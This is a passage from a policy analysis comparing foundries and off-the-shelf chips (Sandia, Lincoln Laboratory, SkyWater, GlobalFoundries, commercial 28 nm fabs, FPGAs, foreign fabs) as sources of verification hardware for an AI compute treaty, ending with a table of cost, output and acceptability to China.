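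A co-processor with OpenTitan's main defences might measure 25 square millimetres on Lincoln Laboratory's 90-nanometre process, compared with 100 for the reduced version at Sandia. If half the chips worked, equipping the servers in a pilot covering 100,000 accelerators would take 22 wafers at Lincoln and 93 at Sandia. Lincoln can also stack circuits and put several chips in one module, which would help with an interlock that pairs a trusted chip with a commercial one.

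However, this is a research fab. About 60 people there support more than 40 programmes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory*. Outside customers sign a test agreement, and many want a process adapted to their design. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has delivered more than 400 quantum devices to over 30 groups through one scheme for outside researchers. Making 12,500 identical chips would be different from this work, and yields could be lower on a line whose processes keep changing.

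Lincoln Laboratory does not make warhead parts, so treaty wafers would not have to wait behind them, and visiting inspectors would be less likely to learn nuclear secrets. But it is an American military laboratory, and China would have most of the same reasons to distrust its chips.

### SkyWater

Lincoln Laboratory transfers some of its processes to companies for production. In 2020 it was transferring a radiation-hardened 90-nanometre process to SkyWater, a Minnesota foundry (MIT News, *Lincoln Lab Transfers Integrated Circuit Process to Industry*, 2020). The Defense Department had announced up to $170 million for SkyWater's work on radiation-hardened and other military chips. In 2026, SkyWater was still "maturing and qualifying" the process. This slow progress, even with Lincoln's cooperation and generous funding, is more evidence that a joint fab on neutral ground would struggle to copy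 Sandia's process.

Verification devices could use SkyWater's ordinary 90-nanometre process instead. SkyWater (2022) put the Minnesota plant's capacity at 10,000 wafers a month, about 120 times Sandia's assumed output. A 25-square-millimetre co-processor for each of 1.25 million new servers would take about 2,100 wafers.

The plant in Austin, Texas, that SkyWater bought from the German chipmaker Infineon makes chips at nodes from 130 to 65 nanometres. It brought in $175.6 million in its first two quarters under SkyWater, according to SkyWater's *Strengthening America’s Semiconductor Foundation* (2025). If the plant ran at full capacity, that revenue would be about $880 a wafer, compared with the $50,000 a wafer assumed for Sandia.

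The quantum-computing company IonQ completed its purchase of SkyWater on 31 July 2026 for about $1.8 billion, according to Verdict's *IonQ closes $1.8bn SkyWater acquisition after US FTC clearance*. SkyWater keeps its name and its sites in Minnesota, Texas and Florida, and IonQ says SkyWater will go on serving outside customers. The Minnesota plant will probably keep its trusted status under the new owner. DMEA first accredited it in 2010 and did so again when SkyWater was founded in 2017, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*. But IonQ bought the company to develop its own quantum chips faster, so a treaty programme might have to compete with the owner for engineers and machine time.

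SkyWater's older 130-nanometre process, unlike Sandia's, has a public design kit. SkyWater and Google published it in 2020, including the layouts of the process's basic cells. Inspectors could compare photographs of a finished chip with a public layout without the US government first having to release controlled data. OpenTitan's logic would take up roughly 15 to 50 square millimetres at this node, which is manageable. This may be the best American process for a co-processor that a rival's experts need to examine.

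### BAE Systems, GlobalFoundries and Intel

BAE Systems, a defence company, designs radiation-hardened chips and helps customers develop their own. Its 45-nanometre service, RH45, is not currently a dependable option. In July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced $16 million to "reestablish" the service, partly so that military programmes would not have to redesign and retest their chips. Treaty parties that expected to order replacement devices for decades could face the same problem if a foundry dropped its process, though buying plenty of spares at the start would be a cheap precaution.

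BAE's newer service, RH12, uses a 12-nanometre commercial process at the GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York (GlobalFoundries, 2025). The plant gained Category 1A accreditation in May 2023 (GlobalFoundries, 2023), and Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) confirms that this covers 12-nanometre chips. Accredited fabs used to be much further behind. According to the National Academies, if the Defense Department had started designing its own AI supercomputer chips in about 2018, it would have had to make them at 90 nanometres.

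GlobalFoundries' Malta plant is the most promising accredited source for an interlock that encrypts at full speed. Commercial SerDes circuits at 12 nanometres can handle 50 gigabits a second per lane, so one chip could connect directly to a 400-gigabit port using eight lanes. The masks would cost several million dollars, which would be hard to justify for a few thousand chips but reasonable for a large programme. Long-standing majority ownership by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund would do little to reassure China, because the plant operates under US export controls and works for the Pentagon.

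Intel has gone furthest towards making the most advanced chips for the military. In July 2026 it completed a US defence-backed prototype programme tied to 18A, its newest process (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*). BAE also won a $60 million contract to build a library of high-reliability circuits for Intel's commercial process (Signal Integrity Journal, *BAE Systems Awarded a $60 Million Contract*).

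No verification device needs a process as advanced as 18A. The National Academies warn that developing a leading chip can cost up to a billion dollars and that even an order of 100,000 chips is too small for modern development cycles. Chips made with 18A would also be harder to inspect, because the process puts power wiring on the back of the wafer, the side from which Puschner and colleagues photographed their chips. China would also find it hard to accept Intel as a supplier, because the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company in 2025.

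### DMEA's own fab and its contracts

DMEA has long had its own small fab near Sacramento, California, to remake obsolete chips that military equipment still needs. The fab can take orders too small to interest a company, but it is set up for old designs. When DMEA describes its trusted programme, it discusses contracts with industry and does not mention this fab. A verification programme should establish what the fab can still make before planning to use it.

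DMEA's contracts look more useful. In June 2026 DMEA invited offers for Rapid Assured Access, a scheme worth up to $500 million (Jamison 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*). It would give the department and its contractors access to several US foundries, including multi-project wafers, packaging and testing, on terms negotiated in advance. A treaty programme with a sponsor in the department could avoid negotiating with each foundry from scratch.

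Civilian researchers have a similar route through MOSIS, a University of Southern California (USC) service that pioneered shared wafers in 1981. In July 2026, MOSIS signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries that lets customers move from shared prototypes to full production (James, 2026, *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*). MOSIS is also part of a Defense-funded network that is merging with one led by Stanford. USC already supports classified and export-controlled research (Semiconductor Today, *California DREAMS and Pacific Northwest AI Hub unite*). An early co-processor could therefore be made through MOSIS without using any of Sandia's wafers.

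### Ordinary foundries at 28 and 22 nanometres

The 28-nanometre node is cheap because it is old, and it is advanced enough for almost every verification device. Most 22-nanometre processes are refinements of it that leak less current. Foundries in Taiwan, South Korea, China, Europe and the United States offer one or both. Spirit Electronics (2026) has started selling American defence customers access to 28-nanometre chips made entirely in the United States, along with packaging and testing.

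At 28 nanometres, a circuit that encrypts 400 gigabits a second in both directions would need about eight AES cores running at one gigahertz. They would take up roughly two square millimetres, while the cores for just one direction would take up at least 1,000 square millimetres if made at Sandia. Moving data on and off the chip would still be awkward, because many 28-nanometre SerDes circuits run at about 25 gigabits a second per lane. The interlock might need 16 lanes and a small converter chip to connect to a modern port.

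A co-processor with OpenTitan's defences might measure five square millimetres. A 12-inch wafer, the usual size at this node, would hold about 13,800 of them. If 80% worked, 113 wafers would supply one for each of a year's 1.25 million new servers. Sandia would need more than 9,000 wafers to make the reduced version for the same number of servers. Design would still cost millions of dollars, and a set of masks perhaps $1 million to $2 million, so the price advantage would be small for a pilot but very large for a fleet.

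An ordinary foundry offers less assurance. Its staff do not need security clearances, other customers' wafers share the line, and the foundry may not give inspectors its production records. Imaging is also less reliable at 28 nanometres, as Puschner and colleagues' test showed. But the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours to image, compared with an estimated 108 for Sandia's much larger co-processor, so inspectors could examine three times as many chips with the same microscope.

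The Pentagon's effort to replace accreditation with evidence about each chip has been slow. In 2024 the National Academies found that the department was three years behind the requirements Congress had set.

### Security chips, FPGAs and network processors

A programme could also use existing chips instead of making its own. Most servers already contain a security chip that stores a secret key, signs messages and records hashes of the software the machine loads. These chips cost a few dollars each. They are slow and cannot read an accelerator's memory, but a co-processor could use one to protect its key and an ordinary microcontroller for everything else.

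Independent laboratories test many of these chips, but this does not guarantee that they are sound. In 2017 researchers discovered that software on widely used Infineon security chips generated private keys that an attacker could work out from the matching public keys. The affected products included certified chips and Estonia's national identity cards. The flaw was apparently accidental, but a deliberate one would have looked much the same. Makers also cover many security chips with metal mesh to stop attackers from probing them, which makes the chips harder to inspect.

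OpenTitan is an open chip design, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began producing chips based on it in 2025. Because the design is open, inspectors can read the code that describes the logic, but they cannot see the whole layout because it includes the foundry's private cells.

The parties could use FPGAs for faster work. The largest commercial ones have 100-gigabit lanes and built-in circuits that encrypt hundreds of gigabits a second, so a single chip could serve as a complete interlock. The manufacturer would not know how a customer planned to use the chip. The parties could also lay out the circuit differently on each device, which would make it harder for a hidden Trojan to find its target. Large FPGAs cost thousands of dollars each, and US export rules restrict sales of the fastest ones to China. Chinese companies also make FPGAs, though their best are smaller and slower.

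Network processors are already where Petrie and Aarne would like to put an interlock. Nvidia's BlueField-3, for example, is a network card that can encrypt 400 gigabits a second. It has 16 general-purpose processor cores, so engineers could write logging software for it without designing any hardware. But it has about 22 billion transistors, so nobody could inspect it thoroughly, and a Chinese official would have to trust Nvidia, which also makes the accelerators.

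Engineers have little published experience to help them choose between FPGAs, security chips and network processors for AI verification hardware. Developers have disclosed few details about the chips inside their prototypes, and neither Amodo Design's measuring equipment nor Lucid Computing's software is a complete co-processor or interlock. An FPGA would be a sensible choice for a first interlock because its designers could correct mistakes in days.

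Off-the-shelf chips can have the same protection as Kütt and Glaser's 1970s processor, whose makers could not have known how it would be used. Inspectors could buy them at random from distributors in several countries, choosing stock made before negotiations began. The protection weakens once the parties announce which chip they have chosen, so they should buy the whole supply before the announcement.

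### Government fabs in other countries

China has several plants that could make its half of a pair of devices. Hua Hong, a state-controlled foundry in Shanghai, makes chips at nodes from 350 nanometres to well below 90. It is also a major producer of smart-card chips, which protect secret keys much as a co-processor must. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has state-backed shareholders and can make 28-nanometre chips in volume.

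The closest Chinese equivalent to Sandia is probably a group of institutes belonging to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. They make chips for military and space programmes, and American officials would distrust them for the same reasons Chinese officials would distrust Sandia. China can make every device that Sandia can, so it would have little reason to accept Sandia's version without installing its own beside it.

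India's government-owned Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali makes 180-nanometre chips, including processors for Indian rockets. It could supply India's own devices if India joined an agreement. It would be a less convincing neutral supplier for the United States and China, because Indian and Chinese troops fought a deadly border clash in 2020 and India has since worked more closely with the United States on technology.

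Germany's IHP, a publicly funded research institute, may be a better place for a small shared production run. It makes 130-nanometre chips and has published an open design kit, so both governments could check the layout. China might object that Germany is an American ally, but the institute does not make weapons.

### When a laboratory fab is the best choice

The clearest case for using a laboratory fab is to make a small batch of American devices for Chinese data centres, because American officials would rely on the reports from those devices. Sandia could make a slow interlock or a tamper sensor on a few wafers and package it on the same site. In American data centres, a Sandia chip would offer China no advantage over a commercial chip bought at random.

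A laboratory fab would also suit an experimental device that joins a trusted chip to a commercial one in a single package. A commercial foundry might not want to adapt its production line for a few dozen experimental assemblies. Lincoln Laboratory has the better process node for the trusted chip, while Sandia has more experience making parts that must work for decades.

Outside these cases, the government would usually do better to use a source other than a national laboratory. A programme that needed devices within a year would start with existing chips, one that needed a custom co-processor could go to SkyWater, and one that planned to equip every server would use a commercial foundry. The prices in the table are rough estimates, and the last column covers how readily China would accept devices from each source without making its own.

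| Source | Node | Output | Who controls it | Price | Acceptability to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 350 nm, with 180 nm in development | About 1,000 wafers a year | US nuclear weapons agency | $50,000 a wafer | Very low |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 90 nm | Prototypes and small batches | US defence laboratory | Probably close to Sandia's | Very low |
| SkyWater, Minnesota | 90 nm and above | 120,000 wafers a year | IonQ, a US company | $2,000–3,000 a wafer | Low, but better with the public 130 nm kit |
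| BAE's RH45 | 45 nm | None until BAE restores the service | BAE Systems | Unknown | Very low |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta | 12 nm | High volume | Mostly Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund | About $4,000 a wafer | Low |
| Intel | 18A | High volume | US company, part-owned by the government | Far more than the devices justify | Very low |
| DMEA's own fab | Older nodes | Very small | Pentagon agency | Unknown | Very low |
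| Ordinary foundry | 28 or 22 nm | High volume | Private or state-backed companies | About $3,000 a wafer | Depends on the country |
| Security chips | Various | Millions of chips | Several companies, including Chinese ones | A few dollars each | Moderate if bought at random |
| FPGAs | Various | Large stocks | Mainly US companies | $10 to over $10,000 each | Moderate if bought at random |
| Network processors | 7 nm for BlueField-3 | Large stocks | Mainly US companies | A few thousand dollars each | Low for Nvidia's |
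| Hua Hong and SMIC | 350 nm to 28 nm and below | High volume | Chinese state-backed companies | Similar to other foundries | High, but low for the United States |
| India's Semi-Conductor Laboratory | 180 nm | Small | Indian government | Unknown | Low |
| Germany's IHP | 130 nm | Prototypes and small batches | Publicly funded institute | Unknown | Low to moderate |
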